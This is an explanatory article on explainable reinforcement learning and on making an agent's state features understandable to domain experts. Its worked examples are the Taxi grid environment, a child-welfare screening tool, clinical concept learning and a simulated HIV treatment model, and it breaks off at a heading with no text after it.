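# Explaining a reinforcement learning agent in features a domain expert understands

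## How an agent's state becomes the language of its explanation

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent takes an action, its surroundings change, and it receives a number called the reward. Over many attempts it settles on behaviour that collects a lot of reward. Engineers have used the method for video games, robots, traffic lights, power grids and the choice of drug treatments. The trained agent is often a neural network, and a doctor or an engineer can't tell from the network's weights why the agent chose one action over another. Explainable reinforcement learning is the research field that tries to explain these choices.

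Explaining an agent's action requires describing the situation the agent was in. A doctor who asks why an agent recommends stopping a drug expects an answer about infected cells and viral load, and cannot use one that refers to the seventeenth entry in an unlabelled list of numbers. Many researchers therefore word their explanations in features that a domain expert already understands.

### The decision problem

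Researchers usually write the agent's task as a Markov decision process, a tuple $\langle S, A, P, R, \gamma \rangle$. $S$ is the set of states, where a state is the situation of the environment at one moment, on which the agent's next action depends. $A$ is the set of actions. $P(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $R(s, a, s')$ gives the reward for that step. The discount $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that arrive late. Over an episode of $T$ steps the agent collects the return

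$$G = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{\,t-1} R_t .$$

A standard toy problem makes this concrete. Dietterich (2000), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, put a taxi on a grid of 25 squares, four of which have names: Red, Green, Yellow and Blue. A passenger waits at one of the four and wants to go to one of the four. The taxi can move south, north, east or west, pick the passenger up, or drop the passenger off. The current version is Gymnasium's *Taxi*, one of the practice environments in a software library for reinforcement learning. In its map a bar marks a wall and a colon marks an open border:

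```
+---------+
|R: | : :G|
| : | : : |
| : : : : |
| | : | : |
|Y| : |B: |
+---------+
```

The taxi can be in 25 positions, the passenger can be in five places (the named squares or the taxi), and there are four destinations, which gives 25 × 5 × 4 = 500 states. The reward is −1 for each ordinary step, +20 for a delivery and −10 for a pickup or drop-off in the wrong place. Transitions are normally certain, but in an optional rainy setting the taxi goes the intended way with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. $P$ records these probabilities. The discount matters because the only positive reward comes at the end. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a delivery on the fourteenth step adds 20 × 0.9¹³, or about 5 points, to the return.

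A policy $\pi$ is the rule the agent uses to pick an action in each state, $\pi(s) = a$. For the taxi, one could write the policy as a table of 500 rows. One row might pair "taxi at Red, passenger at Red, destination Yellow" with "pick up".

The Q-value is the total future reward expected from taking a given action in a given state and following the policy afterwards:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma\, Q^{\pi}(s', \pi(s'))\big].$$

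Suppose the taxi is in the top row, second column, with the passenger at Yellow and the destination Blue. The shortest trip to Yellow takes five moves, and the pickup takes one step. Walls then force the taxi back up to the middle row before it can cross to Blue, so that trip takes seven more moves. These 13 steps lose 13 points and the delivery adds 20, so moving south has a Q-value of 7, assuming no discounting and the best play afterwards. Moving west also has a Q-value of 7 because it starts another five-move route to Yellow. Moving north or east hits a wall and wastes a step, so each has a Q-value of 6. Trying to pick up the absent passenger has a Q-value of −3. An optimal policy takes an action with the highest Q-value, and as Dietterich notes, optimal policies differ only in how they break ties like the one between south and west.

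### Three things called "the state"

The word "state" covers three different things in this literature, and it helps to keep them apart.

The environment's true state includes facts such as where the taxi is or how many cells in a patient's body carry a virus, and the agent may have access to only part of it. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) describes the partially observable version of the Markov decision process, in which the agent receives an incomplete observation instead of the full state.

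An agent's representation is the description of the state that it computes with, whether raw inputs or internal network activations. An agent that plays an Atari game typically receives an image, and its network turns the pixels into further numbers that nobody has named.

The explanation vocabulary is the set of features or concepts used to word explanations for the user. In *Explainability in reinforcement learning*, Krajna, Brcic and colleagues (2022) describe the step from machine to person as translating numbers, vectors and pixels into concepts that people can interpret. They add that the right concepts depend on the listener, since a medical professional would want specialist terms while a patient would probably prefer lay ones. One agent may therefore need more than one vocabulary.

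Formally, an explanation vocabulary made of features is a map $\phi$ from states to feature vectors, where a feature vector is a list of values, one per named property, that describes a state:

$$\phi(s) = (f_1, f_2, \ldots, f_n).$$

*STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) leaves the map $\phi$ to the user, who names the features, lists the values each can take, and marks each one as numerical (order matters, as with a row number) or categorical (only whether values are equal matters, as with a colour). The paper notes that an environment often allows several sensible choices of $\phi$, and that each puts different states next to each other. Choosing $\phi$ therefore partly determines what counts as a small change, and the explanation depends on that choice. A difference between the agent's representation and the explanation vocabulary is called a vocabulary mismatch.

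### One decision read twice

Gymnasium gives the agent each taxi state as a single whole number:

((row × 5 + column) × 5 + passenger) × 4 + destination

Rows and columns count from 0, and the places have the codes Red 0, Green 1, Yellow 2, Blue 3 and, for the passenger only, "in taxi" 4. The situation above has row 0, column 1, passenger 2 and destination 3, which makes state 31. The same decision then has two readings:

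| | Raw numbers | Named features |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | 31 | Taxi in top row, second column; passenger at Yellow; destination Blue |
| Decision | 0 | Move south |
| Next situation | 131 | Taxi one row lower, everything else unchanged |
| The state numbered one higher | 32 | Taxi in the same square, but passenger at Blue and destination Red |

The number 31 contains the same information as the feature vector, since anyone can reverse the formula. But it is useless to a reader, because how close two numbers are has little to do with how similar the situations are. One step south adds 100, while adding 1 to 31 changes both the passenger's location and the destination.

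Mishra, Soni and colleagues (2021), in *Why?*, use state 31 to demonstrate PolicyExplainer, their program for questioning an agent. Their imagined user notices that states 28 to 31 differ only in the destination and that the agent moves south in all of them. When the user asks why, the program bases its answer on the positions of the taxi and the passenger. This fits the task because, as Dietterich had already observed, the destination cannot affect any decision until the taxi has picked up the passenger. A person can check the rule "move south while the passenger waits below, wherever the trip ends", whereas "move south in 28, 29, 30 and 31" looks like an accident of numbering.

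Taxi is an easy case because $\phi$ is a few lines of arithmetic. If the agent received a camera image of the grid instead, no such formula would recover the passenger's location, and someone would have to build or train $\phi$.

### What people build out of features

The simplest explanation worded in features is a rule, which pairs conditions with an action. "If the taxi is in the top two rows and the passenger waits at Yellow, move south" covers 40 of the 500 states (ten squares times four destinations), and on this map it gives a best move in all of them. Rules can also use logical statements in place of numbers. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, 2026) describes how to learn such rules from samples of the agent's behaviour. The rules are built from predicates that a user defines, which are statements about the environment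 that are true or false at a given moment. The choice of predicates limits what the rules can express, just as the choice of $\phi$ does.

Other methods score each feature by its influence on the decision. Saulières describes two borrowed from work on classifiers. LIME creates many slightly altered versions of the state, records how the agent's output changes, and fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to the versions closest to the original. The model's coefficients serve as the importance scores. SHAP treats the features as players in a coalition and estimates how much each contributes to the result. In state 31, a good importance method should give the destination a score near zero. When the features are pixels, the scores form a heat map over the image, known as a saliency map, and the viewer has to work out which concept a bright patch represents.

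Users often want a contrast: why this action and not that one? The foil is the alternative action or plan that a user asks about in such a "why not" question. Elashkin and Grumberg answer by searching for the smallest change of features that makes the agent act differently. They measure the size of a change as

$$d(s,s') = \sum_{\text{numerical}} |x_j - x'_j| \;+\; \sum_{\text{categorical}} \mathbb{1}[x_j \neq x'_j],$$

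so that one square of movement counts as much as one swapped location. With taxi and passenger both at Red and the destination Yellow, their trained agent picks the passenger up. Shifting the taxi by one square, or placing the passenger elsewhere, turns the pickup into a move. The only states connected to this one in which the agent still picks up are those with a different destination. That is a satisfying answer to "why pick up?".

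Explanations are less satisfying when two actions are equally good. In another example, with the passenger at Yellow, the trained taxi heads south from one square and west from the next. On Gymnasium's map, both moves start a shortest route from the second square, so the change in direction probably reflects how the agent breaks a tie, though a user could easily mistake it for a reason to prefer west.

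An explanation can also show states instead of describing them. HIGHLIGHTS, a method that Saulières reviews, uses the agent's Q-values to find important states and shows the user a short sequence of behaviour around each. Mishra and colleagues rank states by the gap between the best Q-value and the average over all actions. For state 31 the six Q-values are 7, 7, 6, 6, −3 and −3, so the gap is 7 − 20/6, or about 3.7. Examples still depend on a vocabulary, though a less visible one. Anyone can read a drawing of a taxi on a grid, but a patient's condition has no such drawing, so a doctor sees an example patient as a list of named measurements.

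### Surrogates and fidelity

When a person can't read an agent's policy directly, researchers often train a surrogate, a simple model that copies the policy in a readable form. The training data are feature vectors, each describing a state and paired with the action the agent takes in it. If the surrogate is a decision tree, for example, each branching point compares one feature with a threshold, and the comparisons on the path from the top of the tree to an action form a rule for choosing that action.

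Fidelity is the share of states in which a surrogate or explanation gives the action the agent takes. For a surrogate $g$:

$$F = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \mathbb{1}\big[g(\phi(s)) = \pi(s)\big].$$

Mishra and colleagues report that their trees reach at least 99% fidelity on all three test problems. They deliberately let the trees overfit, since they had the agent's action for every state they meant to explain and did not need the trees to generalise. On 500 taxi states, 99% fidelity allows up to five wrong answers, and the figure does not show whether those errors are harmless. Fidelity also measures only whether the actions match. If two features always rise and fall together, a tree can split on one while the agent relies on the other, with no loss of fidelity. Elashkin and Grumberg avoid copying errors by querying the agent itself about each altered state. However, their search grows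 with the number of states in which the action stays the same, and they concede that the results are only as good as the features the user chose.

In the formula for fidelity, $\phi$ appears only on the surrogate's side, so the agent doesn't have to use the same features. In one example from Saulières's survey, the agent plays from game images, while the tree trained to copy it uses a list of the figures on the screen and their positions.

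### A young field and its dividing question

Saulières covers more than 250 papers up to 2024, and counts 176 that explain a whole policy, 90 that explain a single action, and only 13 that explain a sequence of actions. Decision trees are the most common surrogate. There is little evidence that the explanations help people. Of the 238 papers squarely within the field, 55 ran a user study, and 55 compared their explanations with those of another method. By contrast, Veronese and colleagues argue that the field relies too heavily on user studies and has no shared metrics. Both can be right, because most papers don't test their explanations on users and the field has not agreed on what to measure instead.

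Much of the disagreement over method is about whether the agent must compute with the same features people use to explain it. Some researchers think the agent and the expert should share one set of features, so that the explanation names the quantities the agent used. Others would let the agent keep whatever representation works best for it and translate its decisions into the expert's terms afterwards. Some prefer to build the expert's concepts into the agent as a layer that every decision must pass through. Still others argue that the expert's vocabulary has to grow, because an agent may act on distinctions the expert has no word for yet.

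## What makes a feature usable by a domain expert, and how features are chosen

Someone has to choose the features that an explanation will use. In *The Need for Interpretable Features*, Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022) argue that this choice limits everything built on it, because models are "only as interpretable as their features". A reader who doesn't understand the features can't understand an explanation that uses them. For example, a weight of 0.8 on a feature named x12 is no use to a nurse, even if the model is a linear regression, one of the simplest kinds.

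Part of their evidence comes from five projects in which they built or explained prediction models for experts with no training in machine learning. In online education, the most useful features were broad ideas such as a student's participation, which combines several measurements. But security analysts hunting for infected computers got more from the raw logs of which internet domains a computer had looked up than from features computed from them. Six clinicians trying to predict complications after heart surgery found some averages harder to interpret than the original signals. Experts monitoring satellites struggled when a chart mixed measured values with values that software had filled in. The fifth project, on child welfare, is described below.

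The authors also searched 19 conferences and journals for machine-learning papers since 2015 that mention interpretable features or a close synonym. Only 30 of the 106 papers they found defined the term. Seven of those 30 defined interpretable features as features that people had selected or engineered, or as features similar to those. Only one paper measured interpretability by asking users. The search misses papers that use another name for the same idea, such as "concepts", but it suggests that many researchers use the term without defining it.

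All five projects used models for prediction or detection, and none involved a reinforcement learning agent. The argument should also apply to agents, since explanations of their actions also refer to features, but these projects did not test that.

### When plain language is not enough

*Sibyl* (Zytek, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes a child-welfare project that is the clearest case of readable features that still failed. The researchers worked for a year with 19 social workers and supervisors in a Colorado county, who decide which reports of suspected abuse to investigate. A linear model with 461 features gave each case a score from 1 to 20, based on the likelihood that the child would leave home under a removal order within two years. People had made the features by hand and described them in ordinary English. The researchers added a list showing how much each feature raised or lowered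 the score, and 13 screeners tried the tool on descriptions of past cases.

The screeners had trouble with the features themselves. Some features appeared as a statement followed by True or False, and one screener asked for plain positive statements instead. The model also received a child's age both as a number and as a yes/no answer for each age group, so an age group could seem to matter a lot while age itself seemed not to. Another screener saw that two parents' missing dates of birth had lowered the risk score and commented, "which I can't imagine is protective".

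The researchers responded by merging the age groups into one feature and rewriting "child has siblings: False" as "child does not have siblings". They cut the default list to ten features. They also adopted the screeners' vocabulary, changing "feature" to "factor", "positive" to "risk" and "negative" to "protective", because a positive contribution in the statistical sense meant more danger to the child.

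The study relied on comments and self-reports and did not measure whether screeners made better decisions. Some of the confusion may have come from pairing real case descriptions with computer-generated feature values, but redundant age groups and awkward True/False wording would be confusing with real data too.

### What experts need and what a model needs

Zytek and colleagues break "interpretable" into separate properties. A readable feature uses only words or codes that the reader knows, such as "Mother is missing date of birth" rather than "M_miss_DOB". They consider readability a bare minimum. A human-worded feature also uses phrasing that comes naturally to the reader. An understandable feature refers to a real-world quantity that the reader can reason about, which is true of age but usually not of the logarithm of humidity.

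A feature is meaningful if the reader has reason to believe it is related to the outcome. The feature for missing birth dates is not meaningful in this sense, even though its wording is clear. An abstract concept combines several measurements into an idea that experts already use. Participation in an online course, for instance, might combine hours of video watched with homework attempts.

Two further properties concern where a value came from. A feature is trackable if it is linked to the raw data behind it, as when an average heart rate is displayed next to the original recording. It is also simulatable if the reader knows enough to recompute it. "Test grade over time" is trackable but not simulatable, since it could mean the slope of the grades or the gap between the latest grade and the average.

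Developers have a different list. They want features that are predictive, meaning correlated with whatever the model predicts. The features must also be model-compatible, so that the model can accept them without an error, and preferably model-ready, which means in the final form that gives the best performance. The authors illustrate the contrast with a model that predicts a car's top speed:

| | Horsepower | Colour | "Colour is blue" | Normalised horsepower | x12 |
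|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Human-worded | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Understandable | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Meaningful | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Predictive | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| Model-compatible | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Model-ready | no | no | yes | yes | yes |

The feature x12 has every property a developer wants but none that would make it useful to a driver. A single feature can serve both, though. The example's overall quality rating for the car has every property in the table.

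An agent has no single outcome to predict, so the meaning of "predictive" has to be adjusted somewhat. A feature can matter to an agent by changing the Q-values or by changing which action is best, and it can do the first without the second. The taxi passenger's destination doesn't affect which move is best before the pickup, but it still changes the Q-values because it changes the length of the trip. A developer training the agent would therefore want the destination included from the start, even though explanations of those early moves can leave it out.

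The paper describes its list as partial. The list leaves out whether a feature is causal and whether anyone can act on it, both of which would matter to a doctor choosing a treatment.

### From the model's numbers back to the expert's terms

Engineers routinely convert raw data into a form that suits a model. Zytek and colleagues argue that explanations need the reverse conversion, back into a form people understand, and that common software libraries often lack it.

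Suppose a patient with HIV takes both of two available drugs. Viral load, the number of copies of the virus in a millilitre of blood, was 2,000 at the first of three visits, 10,000 at the second and 50,000 at the third. The clinic has no CD4 count, which measures the immune cells that HIV attacks. An engineer prepares the record as follows:

- The engineer takes the base-10 logarithm of the latest viral load, subtracts the average over all patients (3.5) and divides by the standard deviation (1.2). The result is 1.00.
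- The missing CD4 count gets the average value, 450 cells per microlitre. After the same kind of scaling, this becomes 0.00.
- The treatment becomes four yes/no entries for no drugs, first drug only, second drug only and both drugs. This is one-hot encoding, and here it gives 0, 0, 0, 1.
- A trend feature records how much the logarithm of the viral load rose per visit, which is 0.70.

The agent therefore receives (1.00, 0.00, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0.70). Reversing the scaling recovers the viral load:

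$$10^{\,3.5 + 1.2 \times 1.00} \approx 50{,}000 .$$

A clinician might want to know which side of a medical threshold a value falls on. Semantic binning can show this by sorting values into ranges that mean something in the domain. Zytek and colleagues give the example of sorting land by ecological zone, such as foothills or subalpine, instead of dividing elevation into equal widths. A nurse quoted in *Healthcare practitioners' experiences in managing HIV among young people in Namibia* considers an HIV patient virally suppressed below 40 copies. Equal-width bins would probably put 30 copies and 3,000 copies in the same group.

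| The agent receives | The clinician reads | Conversion |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | Viral load 50,000 copies per millilitre, not suppressed | Reverse the scaling and logarithm, then bin |
| 0.00 | CD4 count not measured, 450 assumed | Reverse the scaling and flag the filled-in value |
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | On both drugs | Undo the one-hot encoding |
| 0.70 | Viral load rose fivefold between visits: 2,000, then 10,000, then 50,000 | Link to the raw data |

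The CD4 row matters most for safety. A scaled value of 0.00 looks like a measurement, and even "450" would mislead a doctor who didn't know that nobody had run the test.

Importance scores need their own conversions, which *Pyreal* (Zytek, Wang and colleagues, 2023) builds into software. Suppose SHAP gives the four treatment entries contributions of −0.05, −0.02, −0.03 and +0.40 to the agent's choice. SHAP contributions add up, so the software can report one contribution of +0.30 for "current treatment". Reversing the scaling of viral load doesn't change its contribution, because only the units differ. Some conversions are impossible. For instance, if a feature averages ten readings, each reading's contribution can't be determined from the feature's score.

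One-hot encoding also causes problems for explanation methods that search for a small change, such as Elashkin and Grumberg's. Moving the patient from both drugs to one drug flips two yes/no entries, so the move would count as 2 in their distance measure, but as 1 if treatment were a single categorical feature. Flipping only one entry would describe an impossible patient, on either two treatment plans at once or none of the four.

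Undoing the scaling and the one-hot encoding loses no information. Binning loses some because "not suppressed" covers both 41 copies and 50,000, so it is worth printing the number next to the label. Zytek and colleagues warn that any departure from the model's own features can lower fidelity, and that a concept that is too broad can hide the real cause of a decision.

### Understandable to whom?

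A developer looking for a bug in the agent may prefer the left column of the table, because the network computed with those numbers. *Pyreal* provides some evidence for this difference. In its study, 94 people rated the usefulness of explanations from 1 to 5. The explanations were for predictions about house prices and students, and used either the model's features or converted ones. Among people without a background in real estate, those with little experience of data rated the converted features higher (3.06 against 2.40), while those with more experience rated the model's features higher (3.01 against 2.73).

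Participants who had worked in real estate only slightly preferred the house-price explanations that used converted features, rating them 2.88 against 2.72. The groups were small (28, 36 and 30 people), so the exact gaps shouldn't be given much weight. The comments may be more informative. Each row of the data described a block of houses, but people in real estate think about single homes, and one was puzzled by a total of 190 bedrooms. "Number of bedrooms" is easy to read, but it still misled someone who knew the field because it counted the bedrooms in a block rather than in a single home.

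Experts also differ from developers in what they want to learn. The screeners in *Sibyl* mostly wanted information about the case in front of them and showed almost no interest in how the model worked. They already trusted their own way of deciding, so features that seemed unrelated to risk put them off. A medical researcher looking for new findings might want those features. Zytek and colleagues acknowledge that a model restricted to features people already find meaningful can't discover unexpected patterns.

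Many patients living with HIV would find the clinician's column above hard to understand. In *B-OK*, a study of HIV patients in a US city, one participant said of the term "viral load", "I'm not sure if I ever knew." In interviews for *They test my blood to know how much blood is in my body*, most participants aged 10 to 14 had only a limited understanding of their viral load results, although many adolescents could explain CD4 cells as soldiers. In *Exploring the dynamics of the quality of HIV care*, a study in the Dominican Republic, one woman said she hands her results to the doctor because she can't read them.

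Professional training doesn't guarantee that someone understands a feature either. *Healthcare practitioners' experiences in managing HIV among young people in Namibia* reports that some health workers with at least a year's experience of HIV care couldn't adequately explain viral load. Whether a feature is understandable therefore depends on who is reading it. For a patient, "the medicine is no longer holding the virus down" may describe the invented record better than any number in it.

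### Getting features from people

Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne (2019), in *Summarizing agent strategies*, base the choice of features on which situations a person would treat as the same. They want to give users a short summary of how an agent behaves in well-chosen states. This requires what they call a world-state representation, which reduces the agent's description of the world to the parts that mean something to the user. In their example, a search-and-rescue robot uses low-level sensor readings and a map. Its designers, working with domain experts, might reduce this to the current map and the likelihood of a collapse in each area.

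The designers also have to decide how much of the past to include in the description. Two patients may have the same viral load today, but a doctor could see them very differently if one patient's load has been falling for months and the other's has been rising.

The obvious way to choose features is to ask experts. The *Sibyl* team watched screeners work without the model for two days, and saw that they spent much of their time weighing factors that raise or lower the likelihood of abuse. In later interviews, the team learned that screeners usually list the two kinds of factors side by side, and used the same layout in its display. Amir and colleagues note that getting a representation from experts is manual work, and suggest letting an algorithm pick the most informative questions to ask.

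Experts may struggle to list their concepts without a prompt. An alternative is to show people the agent acting and ask which concepts they would use to describe what they see, as researchers have done with the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

Amir and colleagues also propose extracting features from strategies that people program themselves. Researchers give each participant an agent that is complete except for its decision rules, and the participant writes those rules, with a programmer's help if necessary. The finished code shows which distinctions its author thought mattered. Researchers can look at where the code branches, or run many such programs and group together the raw states in which most of them act alike.

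Suppose a hundred people wrote programs for the taxi problem, and nearly all the programs ignored the destination until the passenger was aboard. The method would then group states 28 to 31, which differ only in the destination, and so find a sensible simplification that no one had stated.

The method is appealing because people often can't say what they pay attention to, while a program has to make it explicit. But the paper is a proposal and does not test the method as a way of finding features. The method also finds only the distinctions that people make, so if the agent has learned to treat two states differently and no human programmer does, the grouping will merge them.

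### Learning concepts from yes/no feedback

Medical records pose a particular problem, because they contain hundreds of narrow codes for diagnoses, drugs and procedures, while clinicians think in broader conditions. A doctor thinks "this patient has anxiety", and the record has a code for generalised anxiety and another for lorazepam, a drug that treats it. Lage and Doshi-Velez (2020), in *Learning Interpretable Concept-Based Models with Human Feedback*, describe a way for a user and an algorithm to build the broader concept together. Each concept is a list of codes, and it applies to a patient whose record contains at least one of them:

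$$c_j(x) = \mathbb{1}\Big[\sum_i A_{ij}\, x_i \ge 1\Big].$$

Here $x_i$ is the number of times code $i$ appears in the record, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if code $i$ is on the list for concept $j$ and 0 otherwise.

The user starts each list with one code. The algorithm then finds the 5% of untried codes that would most improve the model's predictions, and proposes the one the user seems most likely to accept, based on the user's earlier choices. The user accepts or rejects each proposal. For the concept "anxiety", a user might accept lorazepam but reject "other insomnia", even if adding it would improve the predictions. The user can also read the whole list at any time.

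Researchers tested the method on records of 9,802 patients with depression, predicting who would receive an atypical antipsychotic within a year of a first antidepressant. After ten proposals per concept, the learned concepts agreed with definitions the researchers had written in advance 78% of the time, compared with 65% and 60% for two other interactive methods. The model's predictions were right only 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 67% for a random forest, which is much harder to interpret.

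The users in these tests were also simulated, by a program that accepted every code on the prepared list. A real psychiatrist would hesitate, make mistakes and perhaps disagree with a colleague about what counts as anxiety.

### Letting language models propose features

Language models can now do much of the work of proposing features. In *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*, Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2024) gave a language model a summary of part of the data and had it suggest concepts in the form of yes/no questions about patients' notes. They used the rest of the data to decide which concepts to keep. Four clinicians rated the clinical relevance of the resulting concepts at 2.5 out of 3 on average, compared with 2.1 or lower for concepts from the other methods.

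A set of concepts can predict well and still not match how experts think. *Diverse Concept Proposals for Concept Bottleneck Models* (Brown, Havasi and Doshi-Velez, 2024) therefore generates several sets and lets the expert pick one. On health records, the method recovered four of the five concepts the researchers had defined beforehand.

*Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) tests HACHI, a method in which experts correct a language model, on two hospital problems. In each round, the language model searches for a small set of yes/no questions that predict an outcome from patients' notes. A team of clinicians and data scientists then reviews the result and changes the instructions or the data. The teams needed three or four rounds, each with one to two hours of review.

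One task was to predict traumatic brain injury in children who arrive with a head injury. The first round had a high AUC of 0.92. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it.) But one of the questions was whether the patient had a brain bleed. Doctors usually learn this only from a scan, and the prediction is supposed to help them decide whether to order that scan. Some children had come from other hospitals with a diagnosis already in their notes. Another question was whether the note mentioned a standard coma scale, which reflects how staff write notes more than how the child is doing.

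The team removed the children with earlier scans and prompted the model to write questions about patients instead of notes. In the final round, the AUC was 0.91, and the questions covered loss of consciousness, altered mental status, headache, head trauma and normal gait.

The other problem was predicting kidney injury after surgery. The language model at first used only the patient's characteristics, as instructed, but the clinicians pointed out that the type of operation often matters more. Adding it raised the AUC from 0.60 to 0.70. The team then worried that two doctors might answer a vague question differently for the same patient, so they required definitions with examples, such as "anticipated blood loss above 500 millilitres" for major surgery. The AUC rose to 0.73. A list of candidate risk factors that was never revised reached 0.70, so the extra rounds of revision improved the ranking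 only modestly on these patients. They were more useful for catching questions that predicted well for bad reasons.

Reinforcement learning has fewer examples. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) lists as a limitation that the features it extracts from Atari games have no clear meaning. It suggests using vision-language models, which handle both images and text, to address this.

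*Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes iTRACE, a system in which a vision-language model receives a description of the task with sample images and names the features that a decision should depend on. For a skiing game, it chose the positions of the skier, the next gate and the nearest tree, and the skier's sideways speed. The researchers asked the model 50 times and kept the most common answer. Another model wrote code to extract these features from the image. The code was about 20,000 times too slow to use in training, so the researchers trained a small neural network to imitate it.

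A decision tree trained on these features performed close to a neural network that learned directly from the images, in the skiing game and two other environments. The researchers didn't test whether people understood the trees. They also designed the system to run without human review, so no expert could reject a feature the way the clinicians did with the brain bleed.

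## The six features of the simulated HIV patient

Much of the research on agents that recommend HIV drugs uses a simulated patient made up of six differential equations. Adams, Banks and colleagues (2004) used these equations in *Dynamic Multidrug Therapies for HIV* to study when to start and stop treatment. The six quantities in the equations later became the features that agents receive and that researchers use to explain the agents' choices, so the features came from none of the methods described above.

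### What the equations do

HIV reproduces inside cells of the immune system, including CD4+ T-lymphocytes (the cells behind a patient's CD4 count) and macrophages, which swallow germs. Infected cells release new virus. The body responds with cytotoxic T-lymphocytes, which kill infected cells. The model follows six quantities, each per millilitre:

- **Uninfected CD4+ T-lymphocytes ($T_1$).** The body makes 10,000 a day and 1% of them die each day. Others leave this group when the virus infects them.
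- **Uninfected macrophages ($T_2$).** The rules are the same, but the body makes only about 32 a day and the virus infects them 125 times as easily.
- **Infected CD4+ T-lymphocytes ($T_1^*$).** Every newly infected cell joins this group. Half die within about a day, and cytotoxic cells kill more.
- **Infected macrophages ($T_2^*$).** These follow the same rules as infected lymphocytes.
- **Free virus ($V$).** This is the viral load. It rises as infected cells release virus and falls as the body clears it.
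- **Immune response ($E$).** This is the number of cytotoxic T-lymphocytes that target HIV.

Two classes of drug act on these quantities. A reverse transcriptase inhibitor blocks new infections, with an efficacy $\epsilon_1$ between 0 and 1, and works only about a third as well in macrophages ($f = 0.34$). A protease inhibitor, with efficacy $\epsilon_2$, reduces the infectious virus that infected cells release. Both affect how fast the amount of free virus changes:

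$$\frac{dV}{dt} = (1-\epsilon_2)\,N_T\,\delta\,(T_1^*+T_2^*) \;-\; cV \;-\; (u_1 k_1 T_1 + u_2 k_2 T_2)\,V .$$

The first term is the production of virus by infected cells, which die at a rate of $\delta = 0.7$ per day and each yield $N_T = 100$ particles. The second is the clearance of virus, at a rate of $c = 13$ per day. The third is the loss of particles that leave the blood by entering cells, one for each newly infected cell. The constants $k_1$ and $k_2$ are infection rates. The reverse transcriptase inhibitor fails to block a share $u_1 = 1-\epsilon_1$ of infections in lymphocytes and $u_2 = 1-f\epsilon_1$ in macrophages.

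An untreated patient may have 63,919 copies of the virus and 11,991 infected cells per millilitre. Each day the infected cells release about 839,000 new copies, the body clears about 831,000, and about 8,400 enter cells. These losses balance production, so the viral load stays constant. A protease inhibitor with an efficacy of 0.3 cuts production to about 588,000 copies a day, and the viral load starts to fall at once.

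The equation for the immune response explains why anyone would want to interrupt treatment. With $I = T_1^* + T_2^*$ for all infected cells, it reads

$$\frac{dE}{dt} = \lambda_E + \frac{b_E\, I}{I+K_b}E - \frac{d_E\, I}{I+K_d}E - \delta_E E .$$

Infected cells stimulate cytotoxic cells to multiply (the second term), but large numbers of infected cells also impair the immune system (the third term). The first term is a small constant supply of cytotoxic cells, and the last is their natural death. With the published constants, cytotoxic cells multiply faster than they die only when there are between about 80 and 1,200 infected cells per millilitre. A patient with 12,000 infected cells per millilitre is far above that range, and drugs that remove almost all infected cells also remove the stimulus. A well-timed break in treatment can bring the number of infected cells back into the range.

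### An unhealthy and a healthy patient

Without drugs, an infected patient in this model can settle into either of two stable states, which Adams and colleagues label "unhealthy" and "healthy".

| Feature (per millilitre) | "Unhealthy" | "Healthy" |
|---|---|---|
| Uninfected CD4+ T-lymphocytes | 163,573 | 967,839 |
| Infected CD4+ T-lymphocytes | 11,945 | 76 |
| Uninfected macrophages | 5 | 621 |
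| Infected macrophages | 46 | 6 |
| Free virus | 63,919 | 415 |
| Immune response | 24 | 353,108 |

Laboratories report CD4 counts per microlitre, a thousandth of a millilitre, and count infected and uninfected cells together. A doctor would therefore read the first column as a CD4 count of about 176 and a viral load of about 64,000. This patient has lost most of their CD4 cells, the virus is multiplying freely, and the body is barely fighting it.

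The second patient has a CD4 count of about 968, close to the model's uninfected level of 1,000, and a strong immune response holds the virus down without drugs. This "healthy" patient is still infected, and the viral load of 415 copies is well above the limit of 40 for viral suppression used by the Namibian nurse quoted earlier.

### Four actions and one reward

Ernst, Stan and colleagues (2006), in *Clinical data based optimal STI strategies for HIV*, turned the model into a reinforcement learning problem. ("STI" stands for structured treatment interruption, a planned schedule of breaks from the drugs.) Every five days the agent reads the six values and picks one of four actions:

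| Action | $\epsilon_1$ | $\epsilon_2$ | Drug penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No drugs | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Protease inhibitor only | 0 | 0.3 | 180 |
| Reverse transcriptase inhibitor only | 0.7 | 0 | 9,800 |
| Both | 0.7 | 0.3 | 9,980 |

The paper defines a cost to minimise. With the sign reversed, it becomes the reward

$$R = -0.1\,V \;-\; 20{,}000\,\epsilon_1^2 \;-\; 2{,}000\,\epsilon_2^2 \;+\; 1{,}000\,E .$$

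The discount is 0.98 per five-day step, so a reward a year away counts for about 23% of its value.

The constants in the reward give the immune response far more weight than anything else. In the unhealthy state without drugs, the virus subtracts 6,392 points and the 24 cytotoxic cells add 24,000, for a reward of about 17,600. In the healthy state, the reward is about 353 million. One extra cytotoxic cell per millilitre raises the reward as much as removing 10,000 copies of the virus.

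The reward does not include the CD4 count. It accounts for side effects only through a fixed penalty for each drug, which is the same for a patient who tolerates the drug well and one who becomes seriously ill. Adams and colleagues had used an objective function of the same form and chose its weights to balance quantities of very different sizes. Their weight for the protease inhibitor was 20,000, while Ernst and colleagues use 2,000. Neither group set its weights by asking doctors or patients how bad the side effects are.

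### How the agent learns its schedule

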